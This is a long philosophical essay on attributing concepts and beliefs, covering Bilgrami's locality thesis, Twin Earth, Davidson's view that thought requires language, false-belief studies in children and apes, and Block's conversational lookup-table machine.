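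Fodor argued that "Londres" translates "London" if anything translates anything, so the two words should be synonyms, and Pierre's failure to treat them alike would not show that they differ in meaning. Bilgrami answers that the words translate each other in English and French as communities speak those languages, but may not in Pierre's own usage, since he lacks knowledge that the translation depends on. Bilgrami also rejects Fodor's proposal that a difference in syntax between two inner names is enough to solve the puzzle. This argument bears on the later discussion of inner workings.

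Many philosophers deal with Pierre by dividing content in two. They start from externalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the position that the contents of our attitudes depend constitutively on items in the external world. Hilary Putnam argued for such a view in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth know no chemistry and would describe their liquids in the same words. Putnam held that they still mean different things by "water", because Oscar refers to H2O and his double refers to XYZ.

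Philosophers call content that depends on the surroundings in this way *wide*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines *narrow* content as content that any exact duplicate of a person must share. On the two-content view, Oscar and his double have the same narrow content but different wide contents, while Pierre's two names have one wide content and two narrow ones. Wide content fixes what a belief is about, and narrow content explains what the believer does.

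John Perry's example of a bear shows the appeal of this arrangement. Two hikers who each think "A bear is about to attack me" will curl up and keep still, although their thoughts concern different people. If both think that the bear is about to attack the first hiker, she curls up and the other runs for help. What they do seems to depend on how they think of the situation, whichever person the thought is about. Sztencel doubts that one can separate how people think from whom they are thinking about so cleanly. Someone who thinks "his trousers are on fire" may rush to help if the man is a friend, but laugh if he is an enemy.

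Bilgrami thinks the division arises because people begin with a wide content that ignores how the agent thinks of things, and then need a second kind of content to deal with Pierre. He would prefer a single notion that meets two constraints. First, the beliefs we ascribe should make the agent rational "by his or her own lights". Pierre is merely ignorant, so his beliefs should consistently describe the world as he takes it to be. Second, an agent's beliefs can't be completely at odds with the agent's actual circumstances, which rules out the radical scepticism associated with Descartes. Fodor's wide content doesn't meet the first constraint, and a content that depended only on what is inside the agent would still allow such scepticism.

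This is largely an argument from economy, and it succeeds only if some notion of content can meet both constraints. Bilgrami doesn't claim that having two kinds of content would be incoherent. Fodor and Lepore came closer to claiming this when they asked what would prevent an expression from having the inferential role of "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". Bilgrami defended the two-content theorists against this objection, arguing that on traditional causal theories, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's intentions and the inferences the speaker draws with it, so the two contents could not be so unrelated.

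Another of Fodor's objections would apply to any theory that appeals to how agents conceive of things. Perhaps people can fail to recognise that two of their conceptions are the same, just as Pierre fails to recognise that what he takes to be two cities are one. In an example Fodor borrowed from the logician Benson Mates, someone might doubt that everyone who believes Oedipus is a bachelor believes he is an unmarried man, although "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Bilgrami replies that this would make people ignorant of their own thoughts. Self-deception or inattention can cause such ignorance, but a theory of content should not imply it by itself. The example works only if the community's definition settles what a person thinks with the word "bachelor", even if the person doesn't know that definition. If the person's own beliefs settle it, then anyone who really doesn't connect bachelors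 with being unmarried has some other concept.

A problem with that reply is that people often misunderstand words, and we usually credit them with the ordinary concept anyway. Tyler Burge's case of a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, discussed later, is the standard argument for doing so.

### What the surroundings contribute

Like Davidson, Bilgrami holds that interpreters attribute concepts by matching a speaker's words with salient things nearby. His constraint (C) adds that the external thing that fixes a concept must be picked out in a way that fits the other contents the interpreter has already attributed to the speaker.

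Suppose a man who knows no chemistry says "That's water" beside taps, puddles and a lake. The interpreter may describe what he is pointing at as the clear liquid he drinks every day, but not as H2O, because that description fits nothing else he believes. Jackman, in *Transparency, Responsibility, and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of John Locke, who died in 1704 and may have believed there was water in his bathtub, but not that there was H2O in it. In Pierre's case, the interpreter can link "London" to the streets around him, described as "the city I now live in", and "Londres" to his nanny's stories.

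Constraint (C) also protects self-knowledge. On the usual forms of externalism, the chemical structure of a liquid can be part of what someone thinks even if they know nothing about it. Under (C), the world contributes to a thought only in terms the thinker would recognise.

Interpreters differ over how much externalism this leaves. Sztencel takes Bilgrami to mean that the surroundings give us evidence of what someone thinks, while the person's own conceptions settle what the thought is. Bilgrami's wording in *Reference and Naturalism* is stronger, since he wants content to be *constituted* by the agent's relations with the external world. This is the distinction between the evidential and constitutive readings of behaviour, applied to the world instead. Bilgrami seems to need the stronger claim, because if the surroundings were only evidence, a person's thoughts could in principle vary independently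 of them, and the constraint against scepticism would fail.

Williams (1998) gave *Bilgrami on belief and meaning*, a paper for a symposium on the book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the subtitle "Is Fregean externalism possible?" The question is reasonable because Bilgrami's theory takes from Frege the idea that thoughts involve ways of thinking of things. Oscar and his double associate the same beliefs with "water", and neither has heard of H2O or XYZ. Under (C), an interpreter would apparently have to give them the same concept, which makes Bilgrami's content look narrow. Bilgrami admitted in the book that "internalism still gives me bad nights", and a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* described a later essay of his as building a world-responsive externalism on an internalist foundation.

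One reply is that content is narrow only if *every* duplicate must share it, wherever the duplicate is. The two men can't detect the difference between Earth and Twin Earth. But a duplicate who had spent his life among completely different things could not share Oscar's beliefs, because they would be wholly at odds with his circumstances. Bilgrami's content therefore depends on the surroundings, but not on differences that mean nothing to the agent. This leaves it rather vague how different the surroundings must be before the content changes.

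Jackman accepts much of this but thinks (C) is too strong. Suppose someone has secretly rewired a light switch to set off a bomb. A man who comes home and turns on the light has set off an explosion, although we wouldn't blame him for it. Jackman argues that beliefs work the same way. If a man ignorant of chemistry believes that water is not H2O, then in one sense he believes that H2O is not H2O. We can't call him irrational, because he doesn't think of it in those terms. But this report of his belief may still be true, as it was when a speaker pointed at Clark Kent and said that Lois believed *he* was strong.

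On Jackman's revised version, (C) applies only in so far as a belief explains an agent's actions and inferences by giving reasons for them. This brings Bilgrami much closer to Putnam and Burge, who could agree that some true reports of belief are useless for that purpose, but it weakens Bilgrami's claim that such reports are false. Jackman also suggests treating the two sorts of report as different ways of describing a belief, not as reports of two sorts of belief, which would preserve much of the unity of content. The revised constraint still holds for explanations of action, where people usually credit one another with concepts.

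### Two people at one tap

Even if there is only one kind of content, people's beliefs about water differ widely. Bilgrami compares a person who knows chemistry with one who doesn't. Suppose these two, the chemist and the neighbour, each fill a glass at the same tap because they are thirsty.

Bilgrami's aggregate level consists of everything that a person associates with the word "water". In Sztencel's version of the example, the chemist's aggregate includes a fear of drowning and complicated beliefs about chemical composition. The neighbour knows no chemistry but associates water with the pleasure of swimming. Both know what water looks like and that it quenches thirst.

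Bilgrami's example is about drinking. It can be extended to a case where the chemistry matters, in which someone goes to the tap and fills a jar to make hydrogen. The table lists some beliefs the two people might have and the actions each belief helps explain.

| Belief about water | Chemist | Neighbour | Helps to explain drinking | Helps to explain making hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This tap supplies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
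| It quenches thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is pleasant to swim in | No | Yes | No | No |
| It contains hydrogen | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An electric current can split it | Yes | No | No | Yes |

To explain the drinking, an interpreter starts with its purpose, which is to quench thirst. She then looks for beliefs that, together with this desire, give each person a reason to fill the glass. The beliefs that the tap supplies this liquid and that it quenches thirst are enough. The chemist's belief that water contains hydrogen is irrelevant, because the chemist would have had the same reason to drink without it, and so is the neighbour's fondness for swimming. The interpreter therefore ascribes the same local content to both people, although their aggregates differ, and the same explanation would apply to Locke.

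Now suppose the chemist fills the jar, stirs in some washing soda so that the liquid will conduct, lowers in two electrodes and connects a battery. She may turn the tap as she did before, but the content that explained her drinking can't explain what she does now. Believing that a liquid quenches thirst gives nobody a reason to pass a current through it. The interpreter has to credit the chemist with the beliefs that water contains hydrogen and that a current will release it. The neighbour might want hydrogen just as much, but nothing in her conception of water would give her a reason to go to the tap for it.

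The neighbour could still perform every step by following a leaflet. The belief that explains her action would then be that these instructions will produce hydrogen, and she may have no idea where the hydrogen comes from. To tell her apart from the chemist, we would need to see what each does when something changes. If the tap is dry and there is only ice in the freezer, the chemist will melt some, and the neighbour may too, since she knows that ice melts into water. But if the experiment produces no gas, the chemist can work out what might be wrong, while the neighbour can only reread the leaflet.

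Bilgrami uses locality to answer the worry about generalisations. Thirsty people in general will drink from a tap if they think it supplies something that quenches thirst. This is a law about particular contents, which Block's general laws could not provide, and it can cover people with very different aggregates. According to Bilgrami, the mistake was to suppose that explanations of behaviour use everything at the aggregate level.

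Sztencel uses locality to answer another of Fodor and Lepore's objections, about how concepts combine. If a man's belief that cows are dangerous is part of his concept COW, it should also be part of his concept BROWN COW. Fodor and Lepore thought it absurd that the content of the complex concept should depend on whatever he happens to believe about cows. Sztencel replies that only what is relevant in the context gets combined. For example, a man eating steak in a restaurant says that the mere sight of a cow makes his mouth water. He may also have views about milk and about cruelty in slaughterhouses, but these are not part of the thought he is conveying to his companion.

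A critic could argue that locality only moves the problem to another concept. The explanation of the drinking uses the concept THIRST, and the chemist may know a great deal about thirst that the neighbour doesn't. If their concepts of thirst differ, their beliefs that water quenches thirst will differ too. Bilgrami can apply locality again, since the chemist's knowledge of what causes thirst is as irrelevant to her drinking as her knowledge of hydrogen. But the interpreter then has to trim every concept in the explanation at once, and two people share a content only relative to what the interpreter is trying to explain. An interpretivist can accept this, but someone who thinks of contents as definite items in the head will find it much less satisfactory.

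### How an interpreter decides what is relevant

All of this depends on being able to tell which beliefs are relevant to an action. Bilgrami anticipated the complaint that he offers no "clear principle" for drawing local content from the aggregate.

One possible test counts a belief as relevant if the person would not have acted in the same way without it, but this can select too many beliefs or too few. It gives the right result for the chemist's drink, because she would still have drunk if she had never heard of hydrogen, but not if she had thought that water made thirst worse. However, she also would not have drunk if she had thought that the water was poisoned or that the glass had no bottom, and we don't usually count beliefs about poison as part of her thought when she takes a drink. If her doctor has also told her to drink more, she may have two sufficient reasons to fill the glass,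 and the test would leave out both because removing either one alone would make no difference.

In Bilgrami's defence, explanations in general are loose in this way. An investigator who blames a house fire on a cigarette doesn't mention the oxygen in the room, and nobody has an exact rule for what she may leave out. People also usually agree about which beliefs explain why someone drinks water, even without a rule. But the looseness matters more for Bilgrami than for the investigator, because he uses relevance to decide what content the agent's thought has, as well as which facts to mention. If two interpreters disagree about which beliefs are relevant, they will attribute different contents to the same agent. Bilgrami's account then has the same kind of indeterminacy as Davidson's and Dennett's, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

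Sztencel thinks Bilgrami created the difficulty by taking too little interest in the aggregate. Bilgrami called it a "pool of resources" for interpreting behaviour, but also said it had no psychological reality and was a "trumped up theoretical posit". Sztencel objects that nobody can draw local contents from something that doesn't exist. Bilgrami also requires each new attribution to fit the contents already attributed to an agent, so those earlier contents must be stored somewhere.

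For the missing principle, Sztencel turns to the psychologist Douglas Hintzman's 1986 theory of memory, in which experiences leave many separate traces in long-term memory. A new situation acts as a probe that activates matching traces. Their combined response, the "echo", is what comes to mind, and the best-matching traces contribute most to it. Being thirsty near a tap would bring up traces of earlier drinks but few of the chemist's laboratory memories. Sztencel identifies the stored traces with Bilgrami's aggregate and the echo with his local content.

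The theory might well explain which of a person's beliefs become active in a given situation, but Bilgrami needs to know which beliefs make sense of the person's action. A chemist may think idly about hydrogen bonds while she drinks, but the thought gives her no reason to drink. And the belief that explains a habitual action may not come to mind at all. An interpreter can't use a model of recall to identify the beliefs that explain an action without some further assumption about how recall and explanation are related.

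Sztencel's argument about storage is also weaker than it looks, because the interpreter, rather than the agent, could keep the record of earlier attributions. The case of the jar supports Sztencel better. The chemist can put down her glass and start the experiment without learning anything in between, so her belief that water contains hydrogen must have been there in some form while she was drinking. Bilgrami could accept this. He can say that each of her beliefs is real and ready for use, and deny only that their sum is a further psychological state that explains something the individual beliefs don't. If that is what he meant, the disagreement is fairly small, though "no psychological reality" was a misleading way to put it.

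### From "uses this much of it here" to "understands water"

Bilgrami framed his account as a theory of content and explanation, but we can infer from its locality thesis a limit on what attributions show about understanding. When we correctly explain why the woman drinks by saying that she believes the tap supplies water, we have grounds for saying that she uses, in this situation, as much of a conception of water as the explanation requires. We don't yet have grounds for saying without qualification that she understands water. The explanation fits the chemist, the neighbour and a small child equally well because it leaves out everything that distinguishes them.

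The gap is widest when "understands" has the teacher's sense of grasping a concept well. How well someone grasps WATER depends on how much they know about it and how their beliefs about it fit together. These are facts about the aggregate, but local explanations draw on only a small part of it at a time. An observer who wants to know more has to watch people act for different purposes. For example, someone who drains the garden pipes before a frost shows that she knows something about water. An observer who had only seen her drink water could not tell whether she knew it.

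The consequence for having a concept in the weak sense is less clear. According to Sztencel, Bilgrami held that locality "dissolves the very idea of content composed of context-invariant concepts". If so, the chemist has no fixed concept WATER that she uses for both the glass and the jar. Saying that she has the concept means, roughly, that interpreters can correctly credit her with suitable local contents on various occasions. The locality thesis alone doesn't settle whether one such occasion is enough or a great many are needed. That depends partly on how far an agent's attitudes must cohere for any of them to count as thoughts. The philosopher Jeff Malpas, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, connects this question with what it takes to be an agent at all.

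## The view that concepts require language

Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature can't have any thoughts unless it has a language, and he believed that only human beings have one. On his view, a thinker must be able to express many thoughts and, above all, to interpret the speech of others, though not every thought needs a sentence to express it. But we can often explain what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, so an interpretivist who holds this view has to explain why our best interpretation of a dog isn't correct.

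### The dog and the oak

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm held that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

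Davidson asked how the dog chasing the cat thinks of the oak. If the oak is the oldest tree in view, does the dog think of it as the oldest, or as the tree the cat climbed last time? We could ask a person who had been chasing the cat, and she might accept one description and reject the other, as Lois Lane accepts that Superman can fly but denies that Clark Kent can. With the dog, Davidson found it hard even to make sense of the questions. He also thought that we recognise reports of belief partly by the fact that describing the same thing differently can make them false. If no description suits the dog better than another, perhaps we are not reporting a belief.

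We could say only that the dog believes, *of that oak*, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that this still implies that the dog has some way of picking out the oak. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it should have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. The dog needn't have any particular one of these beliefs, but unless it has many of them, we would have no reason to say that its belief is about a tree. Davidson thought that wherever we start, we soon come to beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in a dog.

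Davidson admitted that these points suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, finds them weaker still. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, language is necessary only if nothing else could give beliefs definite contents. Fodor, for example, holds that creatures think in an inner language, which an animal could have without speaking or understanding a public one.

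Davidson accepted that attributing beliefs to animals works and that we have no practical alternative. He compared it to someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles explaining a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. That person might be justified in saying so, but would be wrong. The better explanation is that the missile's designers wanted to destroy aeroplanes and built it to do so. Davidson granted that many animals are far more like us than missiles are in the range of what they do, and that we often have no better way to explain their behaviour. He therefore had to explain what a dog lacks by not having language.

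### The missing coin

Davidson's argument has three premises:

1. To have any attitude with a content, such as a hope or a fear, a creature must have a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.

If all three are true, creatures without language have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The story of the dog supports the claim about background beliefs, since hoping that the cat is up the oak takes as much knowledge of cats and trees as believing it does. The claim that believers need the concept of belief is much less obvious. Malcolm thought that a dog could believe something without being aware that it believed it, and that only the awareness required language.

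Davidson defended the premise by considering surprise. Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and so come to think that his earlier belief was false. Just losing the old belief isn't enough. Thinking that it was false is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson held that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind, though he didn't say that people think about their beliefs all the time.

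The man also learns that what is in his pocket doesn't depend on what he thinks is there. So for Davidson, having the concept of belief includes having the concept of objective truth, which is the idea that things are a certain way regardless of what anyone believes.

A speechless creature might seem to show surprise too. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature. Arthur has learned to soften metal in a fire and hammer it into shape. One day he finds a metal that won't soften. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought this would be strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts, but objected that Weiss's description of his movements assumed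 what it was meant to show.

To link language with the concept of belief, Davidson pointed out that people who talk to each other must have the concept of belief. Two people can disagree about whether the coin is in the pocket only if both have the same claim in mind and each takes the other to live in the same world. This shows that communication is enough for the concept of objective truth, but Davidson also needed to show that a creature can't acquire the concept in any other way. He wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this," and offered an analogy instead.

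### Triangulation

Someone bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but often couldn't tell how far away it was. Someone who can move can look at it from two places and work out the distance from the angles. Davidson suggested that we get our idea of an objective world in a similar way, when two creatures respond to the same object and language forms the baseline between them.

In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson applied triangulation to a second problem, how to identify what a creature is responding to. A dog that has often heard a bell before being fed will salivate when the bell rings, and we say that it is responding to the bell. But vibrations in the air near its ears would produce the same response, and so would the right activity in its nerves, so we need a reason to pick the bell. The same problem arises with a child who has learned to say "table" when a table is in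 view.

Davidson answered that we find tables similar to one another, as the child does, and we also find the child's responses to them similar. We can then draw one line from the child to the table and another from ourselves to the table, and the child is responding to whatever is where the lines meet. Davidson insisted that this is more than a way of finding out what the child has in mind. He held that if a creature had always been alone, there would be no answer to what its thoughts were about.

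A dog and its trainer both respond to the bell, so they form a triangle of this sort without speech. Davidson accepted this but denied that it is enough for thought, because nothing in the arrangement shows that the dog has the idea of a bell that both of them can hear. He thought that having this idea requires the two creatures to communicate.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that a thinker can get the idea of error on his own. A man sees what he takes to be a person standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, he sees only a small withered tree. Since people don't turn into trees, he has to give up one of his beliefs. If he has the concept of belief, he can apply it to his earlier mistake without talking to anyone. Even Davidson's surveying analogy seems to support Ludwig, because a surveyor who is free to move can triangulate without a companion.

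Even if the idea of error required a second point of view, it might not require speech. Someone watching Malcolm's dog can contrast where the dog seems to think the cat is with where the cat is. As Ludwig notes, Davidson can't object that the dog has no point of view, because his argument is supposed to establish that. Roskies similarly sees no reason why joint action wouldn't work as well as speech.

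Triangulation also does less to fix what a thought is about than Davidson hoped. Adding a second creature rules out events on the child's skin, since the two don't share a skin, but their responses still have many other causes in common. In Ludwig's example, two people watching television news exclaim at the same moment. They could be responding to the lit screen, the signal, something in the studio or an event on the other side of the world. We know which answer is natural, but the pattern of causes alone doesn't determine it.

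### Brandom's parrot

The American philosopher Robert Brandom also connects concepts with language, but he starts from inference rather than the concept of belief. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he considered a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be as reliable as any human observer, but Brandom denied that it has the concept RED, because it doesn't grasp what follows from calling something red or what that rules out.

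A person who calls a tomato red is committed to its being coloured. She can't consistently add that it is green all over, and if challenged, she can give a reason, such as that it is scarlet. A parrot that says "red" treats none of its sounds as bearing on the others. Brandom held that the content of a concept consists in such connections, and that to grasp the concept is to be able to use those connections in practice. Since people undertake commitments and ask for reasons by making assertions, he concluded that only creatures with a language have concepts in the full sense.

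The parrot is a good counterexample to the idea that sorting things correctly is enough for having a concept. An observer would learn little by showing the bird another hundred red objects, but could learn something by checking whether it ever treats "red" and "green" as incompatible.

It is less clear that the connections must hold between sentences. Suppose a bird has learned that red berries are sweet and green ones sour, and it leaves a bush as soon as it sees that all the berries are green. It seems to treat being green as ruling out being red and implying being sour. Brandom can reply that the bird merely has habits that fit together, and that it isn't committed to anything because no bird, itself included, holds it to what it has "said". That distinguishes the bird from someone making an assertion, but whether it shows that the bird lacks the concept of green depends on whether one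 already accepts that concepts are for giving reasons.

### What a concept of belief might be

Roskies argues that much of the appeal of Davidson's argument comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "concept of belief". In a demanding sense, having the concept means being able to credit someone with a false belief and to understand how they came to hold it. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the Sally-Anne task, one of the stories psychologists use to test for this. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to her own box, and children have to say where Sally will think the marble is.

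In the Sally-Anne task, younger children choose the box, and children from about four choose the basket. *Actions do not speak louder than words* calls this result highly robust. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. So if the task measures whether a child has the concept of belief, a child can have beliefs without having that concept.

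Some experiments seem to show that the concept of false belief arrives much earlier. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a study of 15-month-olds that relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events they don't expect. In one condition, which the Illinois News Bureau describes, an actor saw a toy move from a green box to a yellow one and then left. While she was away, the toy moved back to the green box. When she returned, the infants looked longer if she reached into the green box, where the toy was, than if she reached into the yellow one. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief. If they were right, children understand false belief before they can say much, and the concept doesn't require language.

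Roskies therefore argues that the demanding sense makes one of Davidson's premises false whichever way the evidence turns out. It helps that her argument does not depend on the infant experiments, because later attempts to repeat them have often failed, especially those that measure where children look before an agent acts. The best-known experiment of this kind, published by Victoria Southgate and colleagues in 2007, tested only 20 children aged 25 months, ten in each of two conditions. The children watched an agent reach for a ball through one of two windows, and most looked in advance at the window that matched her false belief.

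*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* found no such effect in two groups of young children, and on one measure the second group looked more at the wrong door. In 2021, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* repeated the study on 160 toddlers, with two of the original researchers involved. Even when the toddlers didn't need to allow for a false belief, only about half of them looked ahead to where the agent was about to reach, so the method couldn't show whether they understood false beliefs. Kaltefleiter (2022) tested 185 children at the ages of two, three and four with a different looking task and also failed to repeat the original result.

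In a still larger study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked an easier question. They tested whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. The study didn't test false beliefs, and the researchers, who include Baillargeon, leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the task failed to reveal it.

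Infants may not be thinking about beliefs even when they behave as if they understand that someone has a false one. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) measured infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In false-belief scenes, the pupils of 18-month-olds briefly widened more when an object reappeared from a place where it shouldn't have been. Nine-month-olds showed the opposite pattern, as if they remembered the object as being where the other person thought it was. An infant who makes that mistake will expect what the other person expects without contrasting that person's belief with the facts.

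Great apes had repeatedly failed false-belief tests until Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted a looking test designed for infants. They tested 15 bonobos, 19 chimpanzees and 7 orangutans. The apes looked towards the place where a person falsely believed an object to be, even though the apes knew it was gone. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, used a task that one-year-old children pass and found that apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. The problems with toddlers' looks are a reason for caution about apes' looks too, but the helping experiment doesn't depend on looks. If either result holds up, it counts against the claim that the concept of belief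 needs language.

Davidson probably had something less demanding than the Sally-Anne task in mind. Roskies takes the coin example to suggest a much weaker sense, in which a creature has the concept if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks infants grasp this. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen and then added another. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if only one toy was there. Monkeys and apes tested with the same method also look longer at what they don't expect. Since the infants and animals trust their eyes over their expectations, Roskies concludes that they understand that the two can differ.

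That conclusion does not seem to follow. A car's navigation system also discards its estimate of the car's position when a satellite signal conflicts with it, and few people would say that the system has a concept of error. Correcting a representation is different from thinking that it was incorrect. Ludwig makes the same distinction about the man on the hillside, who can replace one belief with another without having the concept of belief. So Davidson could say that Wynn's infants were startled rather than surprised.

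But the distinction also damages Davidson's argument. He said that anyone who believes there is a coin in their pocket might change their mind, and called surprise "a further step". If creatures can change their minds without taking that step, it is hard to see why they would need the concept of belief to have beliefs.

Roskies also considers an intermediate sense, in which a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute mental states to others. For example, low-ranking chimpanzees tend to approach food only when a dominant male can't see it. But they may be tracking what he can see without thinking of him as having beliefs, and Roskies grants that the evidence is least settled for this sense. The charge of equivocation doesn't depend on this sense. Davidson's claim that believers need the concept of belief is plausible if the concept is undemanding, but it is a demanding concept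 that makes plausible his claim that the concept needs language. He needs one sense that makes both claims true, and he doesn't supply it.

### Could we ever tell?

In *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Couto (2022) argues that Davidson never meant to deny that creatures without language think. On this reading, Davidson shows only that we could never confirm that they do. We are "pragmatically justified" in crediting dogs with beliefs because doing so helps us explain their behaviour, but countless different sets of beliefs would explain it equally well.

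Young vervet monkeys often give an alarm call for the wrong thing, and adults seem to correct them. Couto points out that we can't tell from watching a young monkey whether it realised that it made a mistake or simply behaved differently afterwards. Davidson took a similar view of training. In 1997 he compared toilet training a dog or a child to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow.

Couto can cite some passages in support. When Davidson discussed monkeys' warning cries in 1987, he added that he was not arguing that monkeys have no intentions or beliefs. But *Rational Animals* is hard to read this way. Davidson wrote there that if language supplies something that thought requires, we can still explain the behaviour of speechless creatures by attributing attitudes to them, while recognising that they "do not actually have propositional attitudes". In a footnote he stated his thesis that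 only creatures with a language can think.

The sceptical reading also fits badly with interpretivism, according to which a fully informed interpreter would not miss any beliefs. Couto raises the further difficulty that several interpretations can fit everything a person says and does. If this is a reason to doubt that dogs think, it also seems to be a reason to doubt that people do. Couto replies that speech introduces standards of correctness that other behaviour lacks, but grants that this may not answer the objection to Davidson. Davidson clearly proved less than he claimed, and he himself put the word "argument" in quotation marks.

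### As much of a tree as the chase requires

Bilgrami's locality thesis suggests a simpler answer to the questions about the oak. When we explain why a thirsty chemist drinks, we leave out what she knows about hydrogen. In the same way, we can credit the dog with a concept only as specific as we need to explain the chase. It wants the cat and takes the cat to be up the thing in front of it. The explanation doesn't need "oak" or "oldest tree", and perhaps not even "tree". If the dog would bark the same way at a telegraph pole that a cat had climbed, that is some evidence that it thinks of the oak as something cats climb, which doesn't require beliefs about soil or leaves. Davidson's questions were hard to make sense of because the dog's behaviour didn't depend on the answers.

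Ludwig makes a compatible suggestion, using Davidson's own comparison with temperature scales. A dog's concepts have fewer connections than ours, so we can match ours to the dog's in many equally good ways. On this view, "oak" is too specific for the dog's thought, but that doesn't show that the dog has no thoughts. The comparison worked poorly for RABBIT and UNDETACHED RABBIT PART, but it works better here, as long as neither interpreter attributes the extra detail in "oak" or "oldest tree" to the dog's own way of thinking.

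Davidson could reply that we can use locality to decide how much content to attribute to a thinker, but not whether something is a thinker. If we had only a single action to explain, we could also say that the missile wants to reach something hot and takes it to be straight ahead. Even the modest concept of something cats climb is connected to the concepts of cats and climbing. We can attribute less content to the chemist's thought because we have plenty of other evidence about her, including what she says. For the dog, we would have to look at what else it does, such as whether it waits below a roof when the cat is on it or searches behind the shed when the cat has run that way. A dog can do much of this and a missile can't, so the reply shows only that one chase is not enough to establish that the dog is a thinker.

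Locality helps less with error. Suppose the dog eventually leaves the oak, sniffs around and starts barking at the maple. We can explain this by saying that it first took the cat to be in the oak and then in the maple, without adding that it thought it had been wrong. An interpreter who attributes no more than the action requires should therefore not credit the dog with the concept of belief. If Davidson was right that believers need that concept, the dog has no beliefs, however coarsely we describe them. Anyone who thinks he never established this can say that the dog mistakenly believed the cat was in the oak.

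## The view that inner workings matter

Davidson and Malcolm disagreed about whether a creature must be able to talk before we can say it thinks. Other philosophers believe that no list of abilities would be enough to show this. In their view, two agents could say and do the same things in every possible situation while only one understood anything, because their inner workings differ. They usually argue by describing an imaginary agent that behaves perfectly but, they say, has no thoughts. If such an agent is possible, having a concept can't consist in being correctly interpretable from behaviour alone.

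### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people.

The argument involves a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers write one sensible reply to every sentence that someone might type to open a conversation. They then write a reply to each thing the person might type next, and carry on until they have a branching tree that covers an hour's conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

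The machine only has to find the branch that matches the conversation so far and print the reply stored there. If someone asks whether there is water on the Moon, it may print that there is ice near the poles. If the person then asks whether an astronaut could drink it, it may print that she would have to melt it first. The second answer seems to depend on knowing that ice is frozen water. A programmer worked that answer out when writing the branch, perhaps years earlier, and the machine just retrieved it.

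The tree would be enormous. If a conversation has only ten turns, and the person can choose from 10,000 sentences at each turn, the tree has (10⁴)¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ paths. Programmers who wrote a billion replies a second would need about 10³¹ seconds, which is more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe. Each extra turn multiplies the number of paths by 10,000. Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ paths for an hour's conversation, assuming a hundred sentences of twenty words each and 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of that length to choose from.

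Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". To show that this fits how we ordinarily think about intelligence, he described a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who didn't know his method would think him a genius, and would change their mind on discovering it. Block thought the machine's essential fault was its elementary processing rather than its copying. An identical machine that came into existence by a cosmic accident would have no programmers to echo, but he thought it would be just as mindless.

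A critic might object that the machine's behaviour would eventually differ from a person's. It couldn't discuss this morning's news, and it would have no reply once a conversation outlasted its tree. Block replied that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years can still think, and that no human being could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The critic could answer that people stop because they get tired or die, whereas their capacity for conversation has no built-in limit. Block was happy to accept this, since the critic can only draw that distinction by separating the mechanisms that produce speech from the things that interfere with them, which means considering more than behaviour.

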